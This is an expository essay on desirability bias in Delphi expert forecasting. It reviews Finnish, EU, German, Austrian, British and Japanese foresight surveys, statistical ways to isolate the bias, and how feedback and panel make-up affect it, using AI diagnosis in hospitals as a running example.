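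In a British survey of energy experts, Winskel and Kattirtzi (*Transitions, Disruptions and Revolutions*) found doubts that a wholesale energy revolution was either likely or desirable. This is also consistent with a link between desirability and probability, though it concerns a single broad proposition.

A Finnish panel on illegal drugs gave a very different result. For *Drugs foresight 2020*, Lintonen, Konu and colleagues (2014) invited the 43 members of Finland's network of drug experts to forecast the situation in 2020. They held three rounds between 2009 and 2011, with 19, 18 and 9 participants. The published summary gives probability and desirability ratings for 24 statements, on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus. If we score these steps from −2 to 2, the correlation between the two ratings is almost exactly zero.

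Eleven of the 24 statements had a clear sign on both ratings. The signs agreed in five of these and conflicted in six. For example, the experts wanted drug use to fall as the population aged, but thought it unlikely and described the idea as wishful thinking. They also expected more use of new synthetic drugs and of medicines as intoxicants, and considered both undesirable. For four further statements, the researchers thought the desirability too obvious to ask about. The signs agreed in one of these, an HIV epidemic among people who inject drugs, which the experts considered bad and unlikely. The signs conflicted in the other three, such as organised crime's growing control of the market, which the experts expected. In total, the signs agreed in six statements and conflicted in nine.

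This shows that experts can forecast a great deal they don't want. Their wishes may still have affected their forecasts, because they might have predicted even more drug use if they had been indifferent to it. A few even justified their doubt that organised crime would take over more of the market by saying they hoped the authorities would concentrate on criminal organisations instead of individual users.

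*Probability and desirability of future developments* (Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues, 2022), the largest study to find no desirability bias, analysed a Delphi that helped the European Union prepare Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. Participants estimated when each statement would come true and voted for arguments to support their answers, while software ranked the arguments by popularity in real time. If participants expected desirable developments sooner, statements with more votes for arguments about their desirability should have had earlier dates. Cuhls and colleagues found no consistent relationship, which they called surprising but encouraging. Votes for arguments about feasibility did correlate with the average date, so the method could detect at least some relationships.

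This result is evidence against a strong desirability bias in date forecasts, although the experiments on asset prices gave reason to expect one. However, votes for an argument are an indirect measure of desire. A participant may find a cure for a disease so obviously desirable that she uses her vote for an argument about feasibility instead. Statements about developments that everyone wants could then receive few votes for desirability, which would hide a link that ordinary desirability ratings would show.

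### People pursue what they want

If most doctors and patients want AI diagnosis, companies have a reason to develop it and hospitals have a reason to buy it. It is then more likely to be adopted, and a panelist who gives it a high probability for this reason makes no error. Even a radiologist with no influence can reasonably treat her own wishes as evidence, because they may be a fair indication of what thousands of other radiologists want.

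If this explains the link, the link should be strong for developments that people can decide to bring about and weak for those that nobody controls. The Finnish panel fits this pattern well. The experts rated three developments as both wanted and likely: drug care in municipal health services, joint units for mental health and addiction, and the option of replacing a prison sentence with treatment. Governments and municipalities can introduce all three by decision. The experts also strongly wanted three developments that they thought unlikely. All three required drug use or the supply of designer drugs to fall, which no authority can bring about just by deciding it. Simple wishful thinking should have raised the estimates for both sets of developments.

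Whether a future is pursued also depends on what the decision-makers want, which may differ from what the panel wants. In the mobile-work Delphi, participants were lukewarm about companies using remote work to save on rent and canteens, with an average desirability of 0.75. They still gave it a 75 percent probability for 2030, the third-highest of all 35 scenarios, presumably because employers like saving money. They rated a four-day week, which employers would have to grant, as more desirable, at 1.54, but gave it a probability of only 51 percent.

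People's pursuit of what they want does not explain disagreement between panelists as easily. The same hospitals and ministries will pursue AI diagnosis whoever answers the questionnaire, so a panelist's own wish should not affect her forecast once she knows what they want. But she may assume that others share her enthusiasm, and so expect more effort than there will be. Her wish would then have biased a premise of her otherwise sound reasoning about pursuit.

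Pursuit and wishful thinking lead to the same pattern over time. In the mobile-work study, the gap between wanted and unwanted scenarios grew from 2021 to 2030. That could be justified, because people had nine years to introduce the kinds of remote work they liked and fix the problems they didn't. Overload was the only scenario that participants expected to become less common, from 57 to 50 percent, and they may have reasoned that employers would address it. The growth of the link is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

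Researchers would get better evidence if they also asked who could bring about or prevent each projected outcome, and how much those people want it. Analysts could then compare outcomes that decision-makers want equally but panelists want to different degrees. If panelists still gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they wanted more, decision-makers' pursuit of what they want could not fully explain the link between desirability and probability.

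### People come to like what they expect

A doctor who is sure that AI will take over first diagnosis has a motive to see the good in it, since she will have to work with it. If this explains the link between desirability and probability, people should accept most readily what they consider certain or already see around them. The mobile-work results show little sign of that pattern. Participants thought that overload, constant availability and overwork were already among the most common of the 35 scenarios, yet rated the desirability of all three below −2.4 on a scale that ends at −3. Desirability was also less strongly linked to ratings for the present than to ratings for 2030, although people have had more time to get used to the present. Similarly, the Finnish experts expected wider social acceptance of drugs but had not come to approve of it. Still, people may get used to a new technology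 more readily than to exhaustion or addiction, so these cases don't rule out the explanation for AI diagnosis.

Within one projection, such as AI diagnosis, panelists' desirability and probability ratings would rise together whether they expect what they want or come to want what they expect. The order in which the ratings change can help distinguish the two. Suppose a panel rates both desirability and probability in two rounds, and the feedback after round one shows that most panelists consider AI diagnosis very likely. If people come to want what they expect, panelists who raise their probability ratings should then find AI diagnosis more desirable than before. If wishes drive expectations, desirability ratings should stay the same, and panelists who wanted AI diagnosis in round one should be more willing to raise their probability ratings.

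This comparison can still mislead, because a third cause may change one rating sooner than the other. A successful hospital trial published between the rounds might raise probability ratings immediately but desirability ratings only after panelists had thought about it. An experiment in which researchers gave a random half of the panel an accurate report on how many hospitals have already ordered AI systems, without mentioning whether the systems work well, would be more convincing. If that half then rated AI diagnosis as more desirable than the other half did, expectation would have changed desire. Kauffeld and colleagues collected only a single round of ratings, which cannot provide such evidence.

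### Knowledge and optimism

Temperament can affect both ratings just as knowledge can. An optimist might give high answers to both questions without knowing anything about hospitals.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied how expertise affects such answers in two national technology Delphis, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. The higher panelists rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic their assessments were. Among panelists who rated themselves highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. The business panelists were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it.

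Tichy attributes this to experts' involvement in their field and to their underestimating how hard it is to finish an innovation and get it widely adopted. The contrast between business and academic panelists partly supports his explanation, because both groups gave themselves the same top rating for knowledge but had different stakes. But they may also have had different information, since a manager knows which products her company will launch next year and a professor may not.

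Tichy found the strongest optimism about the least pioneering innovations and about organisational ones, such as new ways of arranging work. This fits poorly with wishful thinking, which should have most influence where evidence is scarce, as is more likely with a pioneering technology than with a modest improvement. Experts who know a simple improvement well may instead forget how slowly organisations adopt even simple things, a mistake they could make without wanting the outcome.

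If knowledge or temperament explains the link, the same people should give high answers on many projections. A general optimist would be hopeful about hospitals, energy and transport, while a specialist would be hopeful mainly about her own field. An enthusiast for rapid change might even give high probabilities to technologies she dislikes, which wishful thinking would not explain. Including unwanted and neutral projections in the survey therefore helps to tell these people apart. Neither knowledge nor temperament clearly explains why the gap between wanted and unwanted scenarios would widen with time, although an optimist may believe that most problems get solved eventually.

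The Austrian survey collected some of the data needed for a proper test. According to ITAS (2003), a German institute for technology assessment, the survey's technology questionnaire covered both the desirability of each innovation and its chance of realisation within 15 years. An analyst could therefore check whether, among panelists with the same self-rated knowledge and type of employer, those who wanted an innovation more also gave it a better chance. A companion survey covered the desirability of almost 400 social, cultural, economic and political trends and their potential for realisation in 5, 15 and 30 years. Those three horizons would allow a better test of whether the link grows for forecasts further into the future than two dates in one study.

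### Wording that sounds both good and likely

The wording of a Delphi statement can make a development sound more attractive and more plausible to panelists than it is. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, treat such framing as separate from desirability bias, with both influencing panelists' first estimates.

Steinmüller's example of a manipulative statement predicts that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because an unconditional basic income lets them eat a balanced diet. Nearly everyone wants better health, and the diet gives panelists a reason to expect it. But the statement can't be more probable than the simpler claim that Germans will be much healthier, since it also requires a basic income to exist and to be the cause. Panelists who find the explanation convincing may rate the statement as both desirable and likely, and the correlation between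 the ratings would then come from how the statement was worded.

Exaggeration can do the same for unwanted developments. One scenario in the mobile-work study begins with the moderate claim that remote work makes employees less involved, then adds that they "rarely show any willingness to help" and hardly ever have new ideas. Participants rated its desirability at −2.62 and its probability for 2030 at 32 percent. A milder version would probably have sounded less bad and more likely, which would have weakened the link across scenarios.

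If wording were the main cause, probability estimates would differ between projections, but panelists who read the same projection would have less reason to differ in line with their wishes. The link also wouldn't grow much for more distant years. Participants in the mobile-work study read the same scenario texts when they rated 2021 and 2030. On average, they rated the wanted and unwanted scenarios as equally common in 2021 but 20 points apart for 2030, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap. It could contribute if people rely more on how a statement sounds when they have no facts to check it against.

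A research team can measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting the panel into two equal groups and giving each a different version of the question. One group might judge whether more than half of EU hospitals will use AI for most first diagnoses in 2035, and the other whether half or fewer will. Exactly one statement must come true, so the two average probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Suppose the first statement has a true chance of 40 percent, and a general wish for AI diagnosis adds 15 points. The groups would then answer about 55 and 45 percent, which still add up to 100. If panelists instead tend to agree with whatever they read, they might answer 50 and 70 percent, and the team could detect this tendency because the answers add up to 120.

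Mixing positively and negatively phrased projections can also confuse an ordinary analysis. Schmalz and colleagues advise teams to phrase all their projections the same way or to reverse the answers to one kind before analysing them. To reverse the answers for a projection that hospitals will *not* use AI diagnosis, an analyst would change a probability of 30 percent to 70 percent and a desirability of 2 out of 5 to 4.

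### Comparing panelists with themselves

A team that has each panelist's answers can rule out some of these explanations without an experiment. Suppose a doctor and a developer judge two projections, one about AI diagnosis and one about robots that deliver hospital meals. Both rate the robots 4 out of 5 for desirability, and the doctor puts their probability at 50 percent and the developer at 55. For AI diagnosis, the doctor gives a desirability of 2 and a probability of 35 percent, while the developer gives 5 and 70 percent.

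The developer's answer on AI diagnosis is 35 points higher than the doctor's. Five of those points may only reflect her general optimism, since she is 5 points higher on the robots too, which she wants no more than the doctor does. The other 30 points go with a difference of three steps in desirability, or 10 points per step. With many panelists and projections, an analyst can estimate this figure using the model

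$$P_{ij} = a_i + c_j + \beta D_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that panelist $i$ gives projection $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is her desirability rating. The term $a_i$ is her general tendency to give high or low probabilities. The term $c_j$ covers whatever affects all panelists' answers on a projection equally, including its wording, the shared evidence and the efforts of people who will pursue it. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference in probability, in points, associated with a one-step difference in desirability, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation.

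A positive $\beta$ would be better evidence of desirability bias than a correlation across projection averages, but it would not be proof. The developer may know more than the doctor about AI diagnosis in particular, even if neither knows more about robots. She may also have come to like AI diagnosis because she expects it. The model can't distinguish these possibilities from desirability bias, so the analyst would still need evidence of what each panelist knew and which rating changed first.

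The model also cannot detect the effect of a wish that the whole panel shares. If all 40 panelists rate AI diagnosis 5 out of 5, there is no less enthusiastic group for comparison, and $c_j$ absorbs the whole effect. Webcam monitoring in the mobile-work study comes close to this case. Its average desirability was −2.90, with almost everyone choosing the lowest possible rating, and participants' estimate for 2030 was 27 percent. If their shared dislike made that estimate too low, the error could be found only by comparing the estimate with the actual spread of monitoring by 2030.

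## Whether wanted technologies arrive later than panels predict

When a whole panel wants the same outcome, researchers can find the resulting error only by comparing the forecasts with what later happens. Japan, Germany, Britain and Austria ran national technology Delphis before 2000, so many of their forecast dates have passed. Most of these surveys list developments that their sponsors want. If desirability bias is common and large, those developments should tend to arrive later than the panels predicted.

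In *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) says its committees picked research areas and topics for their potential and the hopes attached to them. NISTEP's outline of its twelfth survey (2024) likewise describes its topics as technologies that are important to Japan and need promoting now. The Austrian Academy of Sciences calls Delphi Austria "demand-, problem-, and application-oriented". Lists like these contain few unwanted developments to compare with the wanted ones. If most of the forecast dates turn out too early, the panel may have been wishful, or it may have overestimated the speed of every kind of change.

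### How reviewers score old forecasts

NISTEP's 2005 review of the first four Japanese surveys relied on the expert committees preparing the new one. Committee members marked each old topic as realised, partly realised or not realised, and gave their reasons. They knew the subjects well, but they were judging forecasts from their own fields and may have wanted those forecasts to look good. More recent reviewers have looked for outside evidence first. For *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), Japan's Institute for Future Technology collected press releases and news reports, sent the topics it could not settle to a network of experts, and left the final decisions to people with experience of earlier surveys.

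NISTEP's committees rated a topic "partly realised" if it contained two developments and only one had happened, if only part of what it described existed, or if its wording was too vague to judge whether it had been realised. If an old topic had read "Accurate AI diagnosis comes into wide use in hospitals", a committee could have called it partly realised as soon as a few hospitals had a fairly good system, because nobody had defined "accurate" or "wide".

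Reviewers also need to know how the original analysts treated panelists who answered "never". NISTEP took the median forecast date, but a "never" has no date. Suppose 30 of 40 panelists each name a different year from 2027 to 2056, and the other ten say never. If the analyst drops those ten, the median falls between 2041 and 2042. If she counts them as later than any date, it falls between 2046 and 2047. Dropping the sceptics therefore brings the forecast forward by five years, which a reviewer might later mistake for wishful thinking. If most panelists say never, the topic may have no forecast year, and a review that checks forecasts as they fall due will miss it even if the technology arrives.

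A median forecast of 2000 means that half the panelists expected the development by then and half expected it later or never. If median forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither too early nor too late in general, about half of the developments should arrive by their forecast year, and more should arrive afterward.

### Britain's forecasts for 2004

The clearest evidence that technologies arrive later than panels predict comes from Britain. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked the forecasts of three of the programme's fifteen panels. The experts had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had done so by 2006. More than half of the statements due by 2004 should have come true by then, so the dates were too early.

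Three panels are a small sample, and the other twelve may have done better. Forecasts within a panel can also be wrong for the same reason. A recession that stops an industry from investing may delay dozens of its technologies, so a long list of late arrivals can be weaker evidence than it seems.

The programme's organisation may also have affected the forecasts. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, found that tight timetables made participants feel pressed to draw conclusions before fully analysing the data, and that they had done too little work on alternative futures. Experts who don't consider how a development could fail may predict too early a date for it, whether or not they want it.

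### Japan's record since 1971

Japan has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, each time asking about the next thirty years. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true. The Institute for Future Technology's 2023 review of 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys again found about 70 percent.

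Full realisation is much rarer. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the same institute compared the verdicts reached about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey published | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
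| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Topics about the spread of a technology rose from 19 percent of the first survey to 27 percent of the fifth. Spread depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so reviewers often call such topics partly realised. Experts therefore did not necessarily become more wishful between 1971 and 1992.

The verdicts also depend on the reviewers. In 1994, reviewers judged 84 percent of the topics from the second survey to be at least partly realised. In NISTEP's 2005 review, the figure was 68 percent. Technologies rarely disappear within ten years, so most of this drop must come from stricter judges or a different selection of topics.

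These percentages do not directly measure how accurate the forecast dates were. A topic forecast for 1990 counts as realised even if it arrived in 2003. Yokoo did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something came true. But NISTEP's figures for the fourth survey can be split into topics due before 2005 and the rest, which allows a rough check.

| Status by the end of 2004 | 869 topics forecast for before 2005 | 202 topics forecast for 2005 or later |
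|---|---|---|
| Fully realised | 147 (17%) | 3 (1%) |
| Partly realised | 406 (47%) | 61 (30%) |
| Not realised | 316 (36%) | 138 (68%) |

If partial realisation counts, 64 percent of the topics that were due had arrived, and almost a third of those not yet due had arrived early. The forecast dates then look roughly unbiased, since unbiased dates would lead us to expect somewhat more than half of the due topics to have arrived. If only full realisation counts, 17 percent of the due topics had arrived and almost nothing had arrived early, so the panel was far too hopeful. Whether the survey as a whole was too hopeful depends on what the committees meant by "partly" in 406 cases.

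Some of the reviewers' partial marks were generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that came more than five years early, all of which reviewers had marked as only partly realised. One was AI that imitates the brain's thought process. The panel had forecast it for 2017, and reviewers considered it partly realised by the end of 2009, which can only have meant a modest beginning. If many of the 406 topics had also barely begun, the forecast dates were too early by more than the 64 percent figure suggests.

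### Distant and important topics

NISTEP found that panels did better on the near future. In three of the four surveys, about 90 percent of topics forecast to arrive within ten years had come true at least partly by the time of the review. The figure was about 70 percent for topics forecast 16 to 20 years ahead, and 30 percent for those forecast 25 to 30 years ahead.

Desirability bias could produce this pattern, because wishes influence forecasts more when evidence is scarce. But the near forecasts also had more time to come true. A topic that the 1971 panel forecast for 1980 had 24 extra years before the end of 2004, while one it forecast for 2000 had only four. Extra time can't explain the 30 percent, though, because about half of those topics should have arrived even without it. The most distant dates were therefore too early.

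The results for importance are harder to reconcile with desirability bias. Japanese panelists rate how important each topic is to the country, and NISTEP found that important topics generally came true more often. According to the Institute for Future Technology, fully realised topics across the first five surveys had an average importance score of 65.5 out of 100, compared with 61.6 for unrealised ones. If panelists set dates too early because they want the outcome, the topics they want most should miss their dates most often.

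NISTEP's explanation is that people worked harder on the topics they considered important, which could have made up for dates that were too hopeful. Importance is also a poor substitute for desirability because, in the 2005 survey, the answer "not important" covered both topics that panelists considered trivial and topics they thought nobody should pursue.

### Hopes that receded and breakthroughs that came early

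Yokoo describes several technologies whose forecast dates moved later with each survey. In 1977, experts expected a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1992, two panels that judged the topic separately expected it by 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a drug that does this to be developed in 2023 and to reach general clinical use in 2032.

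Almost everyone wants this treatment, so a shared wish may have kept the date within reach. But an unbiased panel could also have moved it back each time. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of happening every year, however long people have already waited. If $\lambda$ is the yearly rate, the median wait is

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

If a technology has a constant chance of about 4 percent a year of arriving, the median wait is 17 years. If it has not arrived after ten years, the median wait is still 17 years, so the panel should make its forecast date ten years later. The chance of waiting more than 33 years, as from 1977 to 2010, is about one in four. One forecast date that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially when the author chose it as an example of postponement.

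Other wanted developments came early. The fifth survey's panel expected 46 life-science topics to be realized in 2010 or later, and 29 of them had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Several AI milestones have also arrived sooner than experts forecast.

Cloning surprised the experts as well. For the sixth survey, they predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become practical in 2015. They had answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. The 1971 panel had come closer, forecasting that laboratory animals would be cloned by 2000. In the Japanese original of her review (2010), Yokoo takes that date to show only that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. She argues that Delphi surveys are poor at predicting breakthroughs because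 the median doesn't reflect the few panelists who see one coming.

Differences between fields are evidence against desire as the main explanation for errors in forecast dates. People presumably want cures for disease at least as much as they want better solar cells or smoother traffic. Yet in the Japanese reviews, medicine and the life sciences have a high rate of at least partial realisation, while energy and transport have a low one.

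### Medical devices that experts dismissed

A review of wanted technologies can show which ones failed to arrive, but seldom what experts had ruled out. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared a foresight exercise on medical devices with what the technology could do five years later. They found false positives, which experts had expected but which did not materialise, and false negatives, which experts had wrongly dismissed.

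Apreda and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to cognitive and motivational biases. They argue that the experts could not consistently separate a device's function from the products they knew. For example, an expert on blood-sugar meters might imagine a less painful needle but overlook a sensor that needs no blood. If she started from the function, telling patients their sugar level, she would be more likely to consider both.

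Desirability bias can also cause false negatives. An expert who has spent twenty years improving needles may not want the sensor to succeed and may therefore find reasons to doubt it. But she could also overlook it through lack of imagination. Researchers would need to ask experts how they felt about each device before its success or failure was known to separate these causes.

### Insiders and outsiders

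Tichy linked optimism to self-rated knowledge and to working in business by comparing groups of experts with each other, but did not check whether the technologies arrived. If the experts with the highest self-ratings had predicted a technology for 2005 and the others for 2010, and it had arrived in 2004, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate. Tichy nevertheless treats the difference as a bias and recommends panels whose members have different levels of knowledge and different employers.

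NISTEP made a similar comparison in 2005, when it asked experts to rate the benefits of research areas in their own field and in other fields. Insiders generally gave higher ratings than outsiders, especially for some areas of space and ocean research. The two groups gave similar answers when they compared Japan's research with that of other countries, so insiders did not give higher ratings on every question. They may have known more about the benefits, cared more about their field or hoped to attract money to it.

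### Overstating a forecast to win funds

Some panelists may deliberately forecast dates that are too early, because an early date makes a technology look like a better investment. Anonymity does little to prevent this, since an early group forecast helps the whole field regardless of who gave which answer.

British panelists had a possible motive to exaggerate their fields' promise. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) describes the foresight programme as a "flagship" policy, intended to link public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. An expert whose field looked promising could hope for a larger share of that spending. But this doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, and an expert could also argue for funds by saying that a technology would arrive late without them.

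Tichy's results only partly fit the idea that experts exaggerate to win funding. If they exaggerated to win research grants, we might expect the most optimistic answers from universities, which depend heavily on public money, but business experts were more optimistic. However, companies want subsidies too, and the business experts were especially hopeful about their country's chances of leading the market, which is a useful argument for a subsidy.

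Researchers could separate exaggeration from sincere optimism by telling a random half of the panel that a ministry will use their forecasts to allocate funds, and the other half that theirs are for research only. This involves no deception if each statement is true of the answers it covers. Exaggerators should give later dates when no money is at stake, while sincere optimists should give the same dates in both groups. Paying for accuracy might also help, because it gives exaggerators a reason to be honest, but it did little to reduce sincere wishful thinking in the laboratory.

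### Slow adoption, changed policy and rival technologies

Experts may also underestimate how long adoption takes, as Tichy suggests. If so, inventions should arrive roughly on time but become widely used later than predicted, whether or not the panel wants them.

Experts allow for delay when asked about it. The 2005 Japanese survey had separate questions on when a technology would work and when it would be available for use. For more than 70 percent of life-science topics, panelists expected a gap of at least ten years. Earlier surveys covered only one stage of each topic, which made the delay easier to overlook.

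Japanese reviewers more often attributed failures to the invention itself. Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason overall and accounted for more than 75 percent of the failures in medicine and health. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space. However, reviewers gave reasons only for topics that had not come true at all, so these reasons may miss many adoption problems among the topics marked as partly realised.

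A forecast can also fail because governments or voters change course. Japanese experts in 1992 expected a practical way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009. None had appeared by then, and reviewers blamed social problems. In Britain, the government that launched the foresight programme in 1994 had lost office by the time POST reviewed the programme for the new Parliament. NISTEP told its 2005 panelists to assume thirty years without a world war or a natural disaster large enough to overturn the economy and society. An expert who follows such an instruction may give an early date because of that assumption, even if she is not too optimistic about the real world.

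Sometimes a different technology provides the service people wanted. The 1992 panel forecast that an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) would cover almost every country by 2004. Reviewers marked the forecast as unrealised because an alternative technology had appeared. About 30 percent of the unrealised communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed for this reason. Panelists who wanted fast international connections were wrong about the technology, but not necessarily too optimistic about the service.

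### Data that could isolate the effect of desire

Desire would be the best explanation if panels dated wanted developments too early and unwanted ones too late, even when both came from the same field, were equally far in the future and needed the same amount of adoption. Few of the studies that checked outcomes had the desirability ratings needed to test this. For the twelfth Japanese survey, which covers about 836 topics, NISTEP's invitation to experts (2024) mentions questions about importance, international advantage, timing and priorities for action, but not desirability. Ecken and colleagues had desirability ratings but compared them with panelists' probabilities, not with later outcomes.

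The Austrian survey of 1998 could supply the missing comparison, because it collected both kinds of rating and its 15-year horizon ended in 2013. Reviewers who had not seen the ratings could decide which innovations arrived, and an analyst could check whether panelists had overestimated the ones they wanted most. The Finnish drug experts' forecasts for 2020 would allow a smaller test that includes many unwanted developments. If desirability bias affected those forecasts, more of the unwanted developments should have happened than the experts expected.

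## How feedback, panel make-up and question design affect the bias

The organisers of a Delphi cannot wait decades to find out whether wishes have distorted a forecast, but they might reduce desirability bias through whom they invite, how they word the questions or what they show panelists before the panelists revise their forecasts. Researchers have seldom measured whether these choices reduce the bias.

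### Feedback in divided and united panels

In the Delphis that Ecken and colleagues analysed, the bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. Feedback can only draw panelists towards what other panelists think, so its effect on the bias depends on whether the panelists want different outcomes.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 40 percent for the projection about AI diagnosis. In a divided panel of 40 members, half want AI diagnosis and answer 55 percent, while the other half don't want it and answer 25 percent. In a united panel, all 40 members want it and answer 55 percent. Everyone then sees their own panel's mean and moves their answer a third of the way towards it.

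| | Divided panel | United panel |
|---|---|---|
| First-round answers | 55% and 25% | 55% |
| First-round mean | 40% | 55% |
| Second-round answers | 50% and 30% | 55% |
| Second-round mean | 40% | 55% |

In the divided panel, the opposing errors cancel, so the mean is right from the start. Feedback then reduces each panelist's error from 15 points to 10. In the united panel, everyone learns that their colleagues gave the same answer, so nobody has a reason to revise. The written reasons don't help much either, because 40 enthusiasts will mostly write about why hospitals need AI diagnosis.

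The united panel immediately passes the usual test for consensus, a narrow interquartile range, even though its forecast is 15 points too high. The divided panel fails the test in the first round despite having a correct mean.

Reporting the median of a divided panel can also mislead. Suppose one opponent of AI diagnosis becomes an enthusiast and answers 55 percent, leaving 21 enthusiasts and 19 opponents in the first round. The mean rises by less than a point, to 40.75 percent, but the median is now 55. Real answers are more spread out, so the median would rarely jump this far, but it can still be close to the larger camp's answers and hide the smaller camp's.

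### What a shrinking gap means

In the divided panel, the difference between enthusiasts and opponents fell from 30 points to 20 while the group forecast stayed the same. This happens whenever all panelists move the same fraction $w$ of the way towards the mean $\bar{P}$. If panelist $i$ first answers $P_i$, her new answer is

$$P_i' = (1-w)P_i + w\bar{P}$$

The new answers still average $\bar{P}$, but the gap between any two panelists' answers is $1-w$ times what it was. The link between desirability and probability among panelists therefore weakens by the same factor. It would weaken just as much if the two camps had disagreed only because they had read different trials.

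If feedback reduces desirability bias, the group mean should fall for projections that most of the panel wants and rise for those that most of the panel doesn't want. This pattern would be better evidence of a reduction in bias than agreement among panelists, which cannot produce the pattern by itself.

Dropout between rounds can also make the bias appear to shrink. The Finnish drug panel, for example, lost more than half its members between the first round and the third. If the panelists with the strongest wishes drop out first, the link between wishes and forecasts weakens even though nobody has changed their mind. An analyst can check for this by comparing rounds using only the panelists who answered in all of them.

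Feedback can even introduce an error if one camp revises less than the other. Suppose the enthusiasts in the divided panel move only a tenth of the way to the mean, while the opponents move half the way. Their answers become 53.5 and 32.5 percent, and the mean rises from 40 to 43. Such unequal revision is plausible, because when general practitioners and mental health professionals rated treatments in medical consensus panels, the two professions differed in how much they changed their ratings between rounds.

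### Who changes their mind

Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, asked groups to forecast economic and political events more than once. Some participants received one of two forms of feedback between attempts, while those in a control condition received none. The researchers examined how participants' confidence, self-rated expertise and views of how desirable the outcomes were related to their accuracy and willingness to change an estimate.

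Accuracy improved in all three conditions, including the one without feedback. Part of the benefit of a second round may therefore come from thinking about the question again, perhaps because people remember something they had overlooked. The panelists in the Delphis that Ecken and colleagues analysed both reconsidered their forecasts and received feedback, so the decline in their bias can't all be attributed to what they learned from each other.

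Rowe and Wright concluded that desirability, confidence and the measures of expertise were not equally useful for selecting panelists in advance. They also found general support for the "theory of errors", which holds that Delphi works because panelists who know less move towards the group's answer while those who know more hold firm, bringing the group closer to the truth.

Panelists' wishes could help or hinder this process. Suppose ten panelists know the hospital trials well and correctly answer 40 percent, while 30 know little and answer 55 percent because they like the idea of AI diagnosis. The mean is 51.25 percent. If only the 30 revise, and move a third of the way to the mean, the new mean is 50.3 percent. If the 30 are too attached to the idea to revise, and only the ten well-informed panelists move, the mean rises to 52.2 percent. Feedback changes the forecast here by only about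 one point either way, and whether it helps depends on whether panelists resist revising because of what they know or because of what they want.

### When revision improves a forecast

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) studied how 252 people recruited online revised their forecasts. Participants made ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave a reason and a confidence level for each. They then read between 6 and 18 other people's answers and reasons, and could change their own answers. Whether a participant had answered yes or no, two thirds of the answers they read disagreed with their own.

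Participants rarely changed their answers, and even the groups that revised most changed only slightly more than one in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so accuracy did not improve overall. On one question, many more people switched from the right answer to the wrong one than the reverse. Participants who scored as more open-minded thinkers on a questionnaire changed their answers more often, but those who had been less confident did not.

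This is less damaging to Delphi than it sounds. The researchers showed everyone an opposing majority, including people who were right, so the majority view gave no clue to the correct answer. Most first answers were also correct, so if equal numbers of right and wrong answers changed, people who were wrong would have been more willing to change their answers, as the theory of errors predicts. For example, if 70 out of 100 answers are right and five of each kind change, that is 7 percent of the right answers and 17 percent of the wrong ones.

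The yes-or-no format may also have discouraged revision, since participants could not adjust their answers slightly. Bolger and colleagues note that panelists in real Delphis tend to change their opinions substantially. They suggest that their own participants judged opposing reasons in a way that protected their first answer. A panelist who strongly wants a particular outcome has a further motive to do this, but the experiment did not measure what participants wanted.

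Exchanging answers can also make a group less accurate. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that participants often gave wrong answers with confidence, and that social influence made this worse. The errors had more to do with group interaction and individual confidence than with a lack of competence. A united panel is in a similar position when it is wrong, because the wrong answer is also the popular one.

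Agreement can make a panel more confident in a mistaken forecast. Bolger and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan with Delphi groups of 3, 7 and 11 people. The larger groups were slightly less accurate but more confident. The experiment had at most seven groups of each size, too few to establish much about accuracy.

Delphi nevertheless has a good overall record in experiments. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of this research, reports that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. These results concern accuracy in general, so the gains may come from correcting ignorance or carelessness while wishful thinking remains.

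Some evidence suggests that groups can correct errors their members share. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, work groups forecast sales using four methods, including Delphi. All four were more accurate than the average of the members' biased individual forecasts. But colleagues who forecast sales together soon see the actual figures and can learn who tends to be too hopeful, whereas panelists forecasting what hospitals will be like in 2035 can't.

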